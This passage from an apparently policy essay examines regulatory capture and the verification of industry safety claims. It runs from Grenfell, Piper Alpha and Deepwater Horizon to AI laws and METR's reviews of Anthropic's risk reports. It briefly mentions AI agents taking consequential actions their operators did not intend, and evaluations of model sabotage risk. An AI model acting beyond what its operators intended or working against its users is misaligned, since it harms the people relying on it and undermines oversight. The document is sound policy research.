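- **Kingspan**, whose insulation was on a small part of the tower, relied for years on a test from 2005 to sell its product for tall buildings generally. The result applied only to the complete wall in that test. Later tests with a newer version of the insulation, in 2007 and 2008, went disastrously, but Kingspan kept selling it.

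Arconic denies that it misled anyone, and Kingspan has admitted past failings while maintaining that its product did not cause the disaster.

The outside checkers could have stopped much of this. According to the inquiry, the manufacturers' strategies succeeded largely because the BBA was incompetent and too willing to accommodate its customers. The local council's building control department, which had to check that the refurbishment met the regulations, did not properly scrutinise the choice of materials. Elsewhere, builders could hire private inspectors instead. The inquiry found that these inspectors' wish to keep customers conflicted with their public duty, and that competition with them created a similar conflict for councils.

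The government also had evidence from a test it commissioned in 2001, in which panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but it neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. A fatal fire in 2009 at Lakanal House, another London block, did not lead to an urgent review either. Manufacturers, a laboratory and a government department therefore each held some of the evidence that could have prevented the disaster.

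In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new tall blocks of flats, replacing part of the goal with a prescriptive rule. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a national regulator to take over building control for high-rise housing, so builders there can no longer choose their inspector. Those responsible for occupied towers must also prepare a safety case. The inquiry wanted the regulator to take over product certification too, and manufacturers to give it the full testing history of any product it certified, which would make it harder to show one pass and hide the failures. In February 2025 the government accepted most of the inquiry's 58 recommendations in full, but it resisted making the regulator responsible for certification because that would give the regulator a conflict of interest of its own.

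### Honest people, slanted results

The inquiry found deliberate deception, but a firm's assessment can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, draws on research into how organisations make decisions. A large firm cannot have everyone consider everything, so it divides up the work and develops routines that direct people's attention. These routines make the firm efficient, but they can filter out the signs of risk and change that the regulator wants it to find. Bamberger expects the problem to be worst where the regulator's aim conflicts with the firm's main business.

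In an invented example, a modelling team faces ten choices, such as how many years of data to use and whether to leave out an unusual year. Each has two defensible options, one of which gives an estimate 5% lower than the other. If the team always ends up with the lower option, its final estimate will be 40% lower than if it had always taken the higher one. Five or six such choices would be enough to produce the gap found in the German loans. This could happen without anyone on the team lying, if managers sent back the high estimates for another look and accepted the low ones straight away.

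This could also explain how a German bank might charge a borrower for a risk its model missed. A loan officer may notice that a company's managers are struggling and raise the interest rate, while the model relies mainly on the company's accounts. If nobody's job includes passing on the officer's doubts, the bank as a whole has the information but does not report it.

Bamberger's article argues from other research and does not measure how often this happens. The banking studies cannot separate deliberate from unconscious shading. The difference matters for enforcement because a large fine may deter someone who hides a failed test but will have much less effect on people who believe their own estimate. Inspectors also will not find an incriminating email when the shading is unconscious, because it comes from routines that nobody wrote down as a decision.

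### When no defaults or fires reveal the error

Any firm has the same incentive as the banks when its own estimate decides what it must spend. The operator in the fire-wall example could avoid paying for the wall by estimating the chance of a deadly fire at a tenth of its true value. German banks underestimated the risk of default by almost as much for the borrowers they rated safest. Economists could check the banks' estimates because that group had nearly 60,000 loan records, with about 315 actual defaults compared with the 36 that the banks' figures implied. Deadly platform fires are far too rare to check an operator's estimate this way.

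The direction of the effects in banking is more likely to carry over to new technology than their size, which depends on the Basel formula and on how badly a bank needed capital. Banks shaded their estimates even though they knew that defaults and trading losses would eventually test them. A developer that expects no such test for decades has less to fear from being wrong, though having only a few developers to watch would help a regulator offset some of this risk.

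Plosser and Santos's method requires only that several firms assess the same thing, so it can be used before any accidents have happened. A regulator could give every developer the same hypothetical design and compare their answers, much as the Basel Committee once did with 32 banks and a common set of loans. This would reveal a developer that was unusually optimistic, but not optimism that all the developers shared. The output floor is harder to copy because it relies on a standard formula, which regulators could write because banks had a long history of lending to companies and losing money on some of the loans. For a new technology, there may be no standard estimate from which to calculate a 72.5% floor.

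Grenfell is a single case, and it led to an inquiry because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often manufacturers manipulate tests. It is still closer to the situation of a new technology in one respect, because Arconic had the crucial results 12 years before the fire and anyone with access to them could have seen the danger then. Cladding makers at least had to pass a test that somebody else had designed, but the developer of a new technology may have to design the test as well, and can then choose an easy one without tampering with anything.

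The problem Bamberger describes may be worse when accidents are rare. Basel II required banks to compare their models with actual defaults every year, and an unexpected loss gives even a complacent manager a reason to ask what the routine missed. A developer that has had no accidents lacks that reason, and its staff may take the clean record as proof that their risk estimate was right.

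## When does dependence become capture, and do detailed rules prevent it?

A regulator that relies on an industry for information is captured only if the industry's influence turns its decisions against the public interest. Detailed rules do not reliably prevent this. The British offshore regulator before the Piper Alpha disaster and the American one before Deepwater Horizon both enforced detailed rules, and critics thought both were too close to the oil companies. But detailed rules do make it easier for outsiders to notice when a regulator is lenient.

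### How an industry can steer its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture follows from material interest. He wrote that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for ..." (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Suppose that weakening a safety rule would save three developers £100 million each and cost 60 million people £10 each. The public would lose twice as much as the developers gained, but each person would lose too little to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that capture is a predictable outcome under Stigler's analysis. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies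 "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

Officials may also favour an industry because they share its outlook or admire its people. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and his example is financial regulators who came to identify with the industry they oversaw. Such an official can be honest and still argue for the policy a banker would have chosen.

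Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, describes capture by overload, in which firms send officials more information than they can assess. Suppose an inspector asks how an operator tested the ventilation of a platform's refuge, and the operator sends 6,000 pages that include the answer. An inspector who has ten working days and can read 100 pages a day will read only a sixth of them. A law against concealment would not help, because the operator has withheld nothing.

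Staff also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was known as a critic of technology companies. He later took a stake in the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Hoping for such a job could also influence officials still in government, though not always in the industry's favour. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules, and an official might become more valuable to them by writing rules that are hard to comply with.

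### What would count as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a demanding standard for calling regulation captured. A critic has to show that regulation has moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Wei and colleagues use a similar test, adapted partly from Carpenter, which requires a policy outcome that harms the public interest and industry influence that produced it. Neither a policy that fails without any industry involvement nor lobbying that leads to a good policy counts as capture.

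Reliance on an industry's knowledge does not meet this standard by itself. Lodge and Hood (2024), in *The Risk of Risk Regulation*, describe a dilemma that has occupied researchers for at least 30 years. A regulator that stays close to an industry can learn what the industry knows but risks capture, while one that keeps its distance is more independent but less well informed. Some closeness is necessary despite the risk. The British nuclear inspectors were assessing a design that the EPR's designers had submitted, and they still made the designers add a back-up safety system.

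Suppose an inspector uses an operator's leak records to decide whether a platform needs a fire wall. If the records are accurate, and the inspector would have demanded the wall had they shown worse leaks, the regulator has depended on the operator and still done its job. If the operator avoided the wall by leaving out its worst leaks, that may be capture, at least on a broad definition such as Wei and colleagues'. A critic would still have to show that a better-informed regulator would have demanded the wall, and that the omission explains the decision better than the inspector's workload does.

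Both parts of the test are hard to satisfy. People disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should aim for, they got 14 different goals. Small budgets, weak laws and honest mistakes also produce lenient decisions, so a regulator can serve the public badly for years without anyone being able to establish why. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove because the industry may have done nothing deliberate.

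### The North Sea before Piper Alpha

If vague goals were the main cause of capture, detailed rules should make a regulator much safer from it. One test is Britain's offshore regulator before 1988, the Petroleum Engineering Division of the Department of Energy, which enforced the detailed regulations of the 1970s. Paterson reports that the division also licensed exploration and production. An order to stop unsafe work could therefore delay production that the division had licensed.

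The government had a chance to separate the two jobs after a well blew out on Ekofisk Bravo, a platform in Norwegian waters, in 1977. It set up the Burgoyne committee, which in 1980 advised leaving both with the Department of Energy. Two members, Mr Lyons and Mr Miller, dissented, warning of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" linking the regulator and the industry. Paterson suggests that they may have been suspicious because the division held on to its role so tenaciously.

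The dissenters described much the same thing as Kwak, but they raised it only as a possibility. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha provides better evidence that the regulator was failing the public. He judged its inspections too superficial to reveal much about whether a platform was safe, and he did not think they were an effective way to assess how operators managed safety. On his recommendation, the government transferred responsibility for offshore safety to HSE.

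This still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. A division with too few inspectors, or one that thought its job was to look at equipment, could have inspected just as superficially without any pressure from oil companies. The government also wanted the oil for its own reasons, so officials might have been lenient with operators without being asked. And since 1977 the division had been enforcing some general duties alongside the detailed rules. The case does show that a large body of detailed rules neither made the inspections thorough nor kept the regulator at a distance from the industry.

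### The Minerals Management Service

The American offshore regulator, MMS, had an even wider conflict of interest. It regulated drilling while also promoting energy development and collecting the government's revenue from it. The government split these functions between three bodies in May 2010, the month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

Flournoy, Andreen and colleagues (2010), in *Regulatory Blowout*, say outright that the oil industry had captured MMS, and that over several administrations the agency came to treat the industry, instead of the public, as its constituency. They wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation. One of them, Steinzor, opposed bringing British safety cases to the United States, so the report is not an argument for replacing American rules with British goals.

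According to Flournoy and colleagues, MMS adopted safety standards that the industry had developed and routinely accepted assurances that a blowout was unlikely. In its environmental impact statement, MMS considered no spill larger than 4,600 barrels. It expected Gulf drilling to spill a total of 11,000 to 31,000 barrels over the 40-year life of its plan. The Deepwater Horizon well released an estimated 4.9 million barrels, about 160 times the upper figure.

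Copying an industry standard into law moves the industry's influence to an earlier stage. When the law sets a goal, an operator has to persuade the regulator that, for example, its valve is good enough. When the law copies an industry standard, a committee of industry engineers has already decided what is good enough, and the inspector only checks that the operator fitted the right valve. Even a regulator that enforces such a rule strictly may therefore be enforcing the industry's view of an acceptable risk. The standard can still be a good one, since the engineers who write it may know more than any official.

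Officials are probably more likely to borrow rules in this way when a technology is new. Dickinson cites the argument that existing agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to industry experts. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather leave most new technology to long-standing general law, such as the right to sue for harm. Companies would then have fewer technical rules to influence, but lawsuits mostly come after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback when the harm could be catastrophic.

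MMS's rules were also cheap to break, with a maximum civil penalty of $35,000 a day. If obeying a rule would have delayed a rig that cost $500,000 a day to run (an invented figure), breaking it would have saved the operator $465,000 a day even if MMS had caught and fined every breach.

But Congress wrote the law that set those penalties, and the same law limited the time for reviewing exploration plans and required approval unless there was strong proof that a plan would cause serious harm. In 1986 a White House council withdrew a rule that made agencies analyse the worst case when important information was missing. MMS also had too few inspectors and scientists. All of this would have weakened even an agency with completely independent staff, although the industry may have influenced Congress too. The evidence of capture is still stronger than in the British case, because Flournoy and colleagues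 also describe egregious ethical violations at the agency.

### What an outsider can see

Detailed rules have one advantage over goals, which is that outsiders can more easily see when the regulator fails to enforce them. If the law requires a platform's fire pumps to run for 30 minutes and they stop after 12, anyone who times them can tell that the operator has broken the law. If the regulator then does nothing, a worker, a journalist or a judge can ask why. If the law requires only "appropriate measures", the regulator can reply that it considered 12 minutes enough for this platform. The regulator may be right, but an outsider would need to understand the platform's fire risks to tell whether it made a sound judgement or did the operator a favour.

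This helps only if outsiders can find out what happened in the test and somebody recognises the breach. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited Facebook, which allowed advertisers to target housing advertisements by race. The interviewee said technology companies had been able to break long-standing rules, sometimes for ten years, because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the rules to the new technology. Each year without enforcement made the breach seem more normal. Even with clear rules, enforcement still required officials who understood the technology.

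An outsider with a watch also cannot tell whether 30 minutes is long enough. A rig could pass every inspection under a weak standard that the industry had written for itself. Detailed rules therefore expose favours in enforcement much better than favours in drafting. Goals have nearly the opposite problem. An industry would struggle to weaken a public requirement to take "appropriate measures" without attracting attention, but the regulator decides what those words mean one installation at a time, often from confidential documents.

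### Do goals or rules prevent more accidents?

It would matter less which approach was easier to capture if one clearly prevented more accidents, but the evidence is disputed. Leveson claimed in 2011 that some industries with safety cases and goals, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim.

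Wilkinson is right that the claim needs a source. It also needs a fair comparison, because offshore oil might well have more accidents than, say, civil aviation under any kind of law. But his own data do not settle the matter either. The series he cites starts only in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so it does not allow a before-and-after comparison. He also accepts that ordinary injury statistics are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, and that it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from other influences on safety.

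The most serious attempt Hopkins could find to measure the effect was a 2006 study for HSE of a different regime, which Britain had set up in 1999 for onshore sites with major accident hazards. The researchers found no direct evidence that the regime was reducing the risk of major accidents. They added that they would not have expected statistically robust evidence, because such accidents are so rare.

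A rough calculation shows how hard it is to detect a difference in major accidents between regimes. Suppose 1 platform in 1,000 has a major accident each year under one regime, and a better regime halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 70 major accidents across both regimes. If each regime covered 300 platforms, that would take about 150 years. The 2006 result is therefore no evidence that safety cases fail, and a similar study of detailed rules would probably have found nothing either.

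Oil and gas leaks are much more common than disasters and can lead to them. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, analysed leaks on British offshore installations from 1995 to 2011 and found a statistically significant fall after allowing for factors including each installation's type, age, location and water depth. This is encouraging, but safety cases were compulsory throughout the period, and better equipment might have reduced leaks just as much under detailed rules. The period also includes the years when HSE's inspectors found pipes and valves deteriorating, so the fall in leaks does not show that equipment was in good condition.

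Researchers have also tried to compare an old British requirement with its replacement. Offshore installations needed a certificate of fitness before 1996, when the law began to require independent verification of critical equipment. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* describes an attempt to estimate what would have happened if certification had continued. The researchers had too little cost data and could not isolate the effect of verification from other changes, so they interviewed people in the industry instead.

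Much of the remaining evidence is also opinion. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases help firms identify and control hazards. For some firms, writing one was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Hopkins cites a former Shell auditor's claim that rigs in British waters have better fire protection than those in the Gulf of Mexico, and he credits the general duty to reduce risk. These benefits are plausible, but they do not show that fewer people die in disasters. Many of those whose opinions researchers collected had also built their careers around safety cases.

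Even a clear improvement in safety after Piper Alpha would be hard to attribute to the new type of law, because Lord Cullen's reforms also replaced the regulator at almost the same time. If the North Sea did become safer, the reason may have been that HSE was more independent than the Petroleum Engineering Division, and a more independent regulator might have done equally well with detailed rules.

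### Influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Developers' voluntary safety policies become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
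| Influence on academics | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be seen with the head of a technology company |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |
| Overload | 1 | Many companies commented on a government framework for AI risk |

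Agenda-setting is a particular concern in goal-setting regulation because a developer that decides which hazards its safety case covers and which tests to report also decides most of what the regulator will discuss. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

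Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak regulation, or none, than about established firms using strict rules to keep out competitors, the danger that Stigler's followers usually stress. Only three discussed the effect of regulation on competition.

The counts measure what experts considered important, not what changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and they showed them a list of possible channels before asking which mattered. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules for such models, so the experts could say little about whether companies would capture the enforcers.

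In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper for the computing ethics conference FAccT, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing law. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat the extent of capture as an emergency.

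Its data cannot support a conclusion that strong. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Some of their mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, may not have influenced any regulator. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that the researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters.

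The categories were hard to apply as well. Two people read each article independently and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35, their choices did not overlap at all. They settled the differences by discussion, which probably removed many simple mistakes, but another pair of readers might have reached a noticeably different total. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for than as a measure of how often companies use them.

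Metcalf (2025) argues that AI is especially prone to capture. This prediction is a reason for caution when designing a regulator, but it doesn't show that capture has happened.

To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a researcher would have to follow a particular provision from its first draft to its final text, identify who changed it, and show that the change left the public worse off. A researcher could start with the efforts Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, in which companies tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Even these cases would be difficult, because a wider exemption could also help independent researchers and small firms.

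## Who checks the safety claims of frontier AI developers?

Developers of frontier AI mostly check their own safety claims, and outsiders who want to test those claims usually need the developer's permission. California makes developers publish their safety plans but gives officials no systematic way to test them. Britain has government experts who can test models but no law entitling them to do so. The European Union has had powers to demand documents and run its own tests since August 2026. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out one of that year's closest outside reviews of a developer when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited it in. Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from METR's published findings.

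### California's "trust but verify"

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American policy institute, described it as filling a gap left by Congress. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the same institute, sets out the reasoning behind the law. It starts from the dilemma that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, because AI changes so quickly, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed to serious harm.

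Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, SB 53 requires them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined this approach, called "trust but verify".

SB 53 is mostly management-based regulation. Each large developer publishes a safety framework, and the law holds the developer to its own commitments. It relies on developers because they know more about their systems than the state does, so the law's effectiveness depends heavily on how well the state can verify what they disclose.

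ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state can hardly verify developers' claims. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to check industry's claims, but they and ARI may mean different things by checking. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer skips the test, an employee can report it and the attorney general can act. But if the developer runs an easy test and the model passes, it has kept its promise, and SB 53 does not provide for anyone else to run a harder one.

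Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the law a first step and say California will need to strengthen its evaluation of models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One member of their writing group has since joined Anthropic and one of their advisers OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of experts is.

### What four laws let officials do

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act. Unlike Britain's offshore law, none of these four laws requires developers to wait for official acceptance before launching a model.

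| Law | What the developer must supply | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | The attorney general, relying largely on tips and press reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | State officials, who can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
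| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act (enforced since August 2026) | Documents, when officials demand them | The EU's AI Office, which can also run its own evaluations |

The New York terms come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade news site The Paypers. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even for the smallest of them, the maximum first fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue. The 72-hour incident-reporting deadline gives officials earlier warning than California's 15 days, but an incident report can expose a false safety claim only after the claim has failed in practice.

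Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but judging whether they were the right tests is much harder. American meat inspectors had the same difficulty judging processors' plans.

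Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Cotra, who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Without an agreed measure, an auditor cannot confirm that a company has kept the risk "low". Cotra would have outsiders investigate the open questions and publish the evidence, which is closer to research than to auditing.

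The EU has the strongest legal powers of the four. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Under the Act, an evaluation can include access to a model's source code, and corrective measures can include withdrawing the model from the market. On the five grades of checking set out earlier, California's law is close to self-certification, Illinois will add third-party assessors, and the AI Office can both review the developer's argument and test the product.

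Martino Lena thinks these powers are more limited than they seem. Most enforcement relies on a Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply. The Code specifies the stages of development at which a developer must disclose information, but lets the developer define what is relevant at each stage and how to describe it. A developer can therefore meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little. The Office could ask for more, but, like the officials who investigated tobacco companies, it would need to know what to ask for.

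She gives an example from OpenAI's published safety document for its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI tests whether its models can do dangerous tasks, but it also trains them to refuse such tasks, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 30. It scores 40% if the tester counts refusals as failures, 57% if the tester leaves them out, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. If the danger threshold were 50%, only the first method would clear the model. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice, and disclosed this to some extent. But neither the law nor the Code required it to present this as a choice, and an official comparing two companies' scores would have to notice that the companies might have counted refusals differently.

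### Britain tests by invitation

Leveson doubted that the American government could attract people able to judge complex safety arguments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, is some evidence that a government can do so for AI. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), it has recruited top technical people on lower salaries than companies pay and found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

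However, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. Martino Lena notes that in 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons for either decision, but in both cases it chose who would check its work.

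A committee of MPs took up the problem in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but notes that AISI "is not a regulator". The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee pre-release access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a public body and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

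The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and most concern checking. The government has no statutory power to access models, nobody independently verifies safety claims, developers need not report incidents or supply safety evidence before release, and officials cannot stop a deployment. The committee also wants the government to define acceptable risk, because it believes ministers who answer to Parliament should make such decisions.

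The committee proposes, among other things, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would be goal-setting regulation much like Britain's 1974 workplace safety law. The committee warns that no single measure would be enough, and notes that most of the firms building the most advanced models are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could presumably still set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a company that found them too burdensome might launch elsewhere first.

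Governments normally have two months to reply to such a report, and ministers' statements from 2026 give a fair idea of their position. In April, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use and that AISI's role was to build up evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

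The government's tone changed after a summer in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, took consequential actions their operators had not intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents. In a letter to the committee's chair later in September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.

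On 30 November, twelve days after the committee published its report, an MP asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 3 December that AISI maintains strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026). He promised work on international agreements and technical standards but did not mention a legal right of access. He also did not say that AISI tests every model, so his statement about testing can be true even though AISI missed Mythos 5.1. The committee's point about relying on goodwill was that it allows such gaps.

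### Models that only their developer uses

Regulating AI at the point of use misses models that only their developers use. Such models matter because companies now use AI to help build the next AI. A company could use a dangerous system internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Weak control over internal use is another of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

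Legal duties usually begin when a product reaches the market, and the EU's AI Act follows this pattern. According to one of the explanatory passages at its start, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

A developer might finish a model in January and give it to its researchers. If they use it to summarise meetings, the exemption almost certainly applies. If they use it to design and train the model that customers will buy in the autumn, the AI Office could argue that its work is essential to a product. The Office may not know that the model exists. Even if it does, it would need to see records of how the researchers use the model to determine whether the exemption applies. But it can demand documents only from providers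 of models that the Act covers, so the developer could reply that this model is exempt and that the Office has no right to ask. The Office would need those same records to show that the Act covers the model.

Laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power have a similar problem, because only the developer knows how much it used to train an unreleased model. Officials can partly get around this because a developer with an unreleased model usually has others on sale, and the AI Office can ask how it made those. New York's revenue threshold also helps, since officials can learn a company's revenue from its accounts. SB 53 goes further than most laws by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state then knows how the developer assesses that risk, but still relies on the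 developer's own account.

Outsiders miss more when the technology is moving faster. If a company improves its models at twice the old rate, a six-month gap between internal use and release hides as much progress as a year-long gap used to. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably think that there had been one jump in capability and no lasting change in pace. The scores of its internal models made that view untenable, and those scores became public only because Anthropic had let METR see them.

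### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. These reports resemble safety cases, since each argues from evidence that a certain kind of catastrophe is unlikely. In March, METR (2026) published a review of a report on sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately work against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

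METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and people are poor at estimating such things. The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

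Anthropic had also counted one missing survey response as a "no". If 15 of 16 people answer "no" and one does not reply, it is accurate to say that nobody answered "yes", but not that all 16 answered "no". In a small survey, one missing answer may matter, especially if the question is whether anyone has noticed a warning sign.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports of the model automating a whole field. In Hawkins's terms, METR undercut Anthropic's argument without rebutting its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so the challenge had some effect. But some of the evidence that reassured METR existed only because customers had been using the model for months, and evidence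 of that kind would come too late for a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Outsiders could not have done this review from public documents alone. METR had seen some of the evidence during other work for the company, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

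Anthropic gave much deeper access in the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

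In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators "employee-like access" and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who are expert in testing frontier models and hold no shares in the company. The biotechnology security group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work as its evaluators.

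METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the METR team thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

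The estimate drew partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index gave a figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Readers can follow and dispute this part of the reasoning, but METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence that readers cannot see.

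### Where Anthropic understated the matter

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a report from August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's policy calls for more concern about the speed of AI research.

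The disagreement was about one sentence. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

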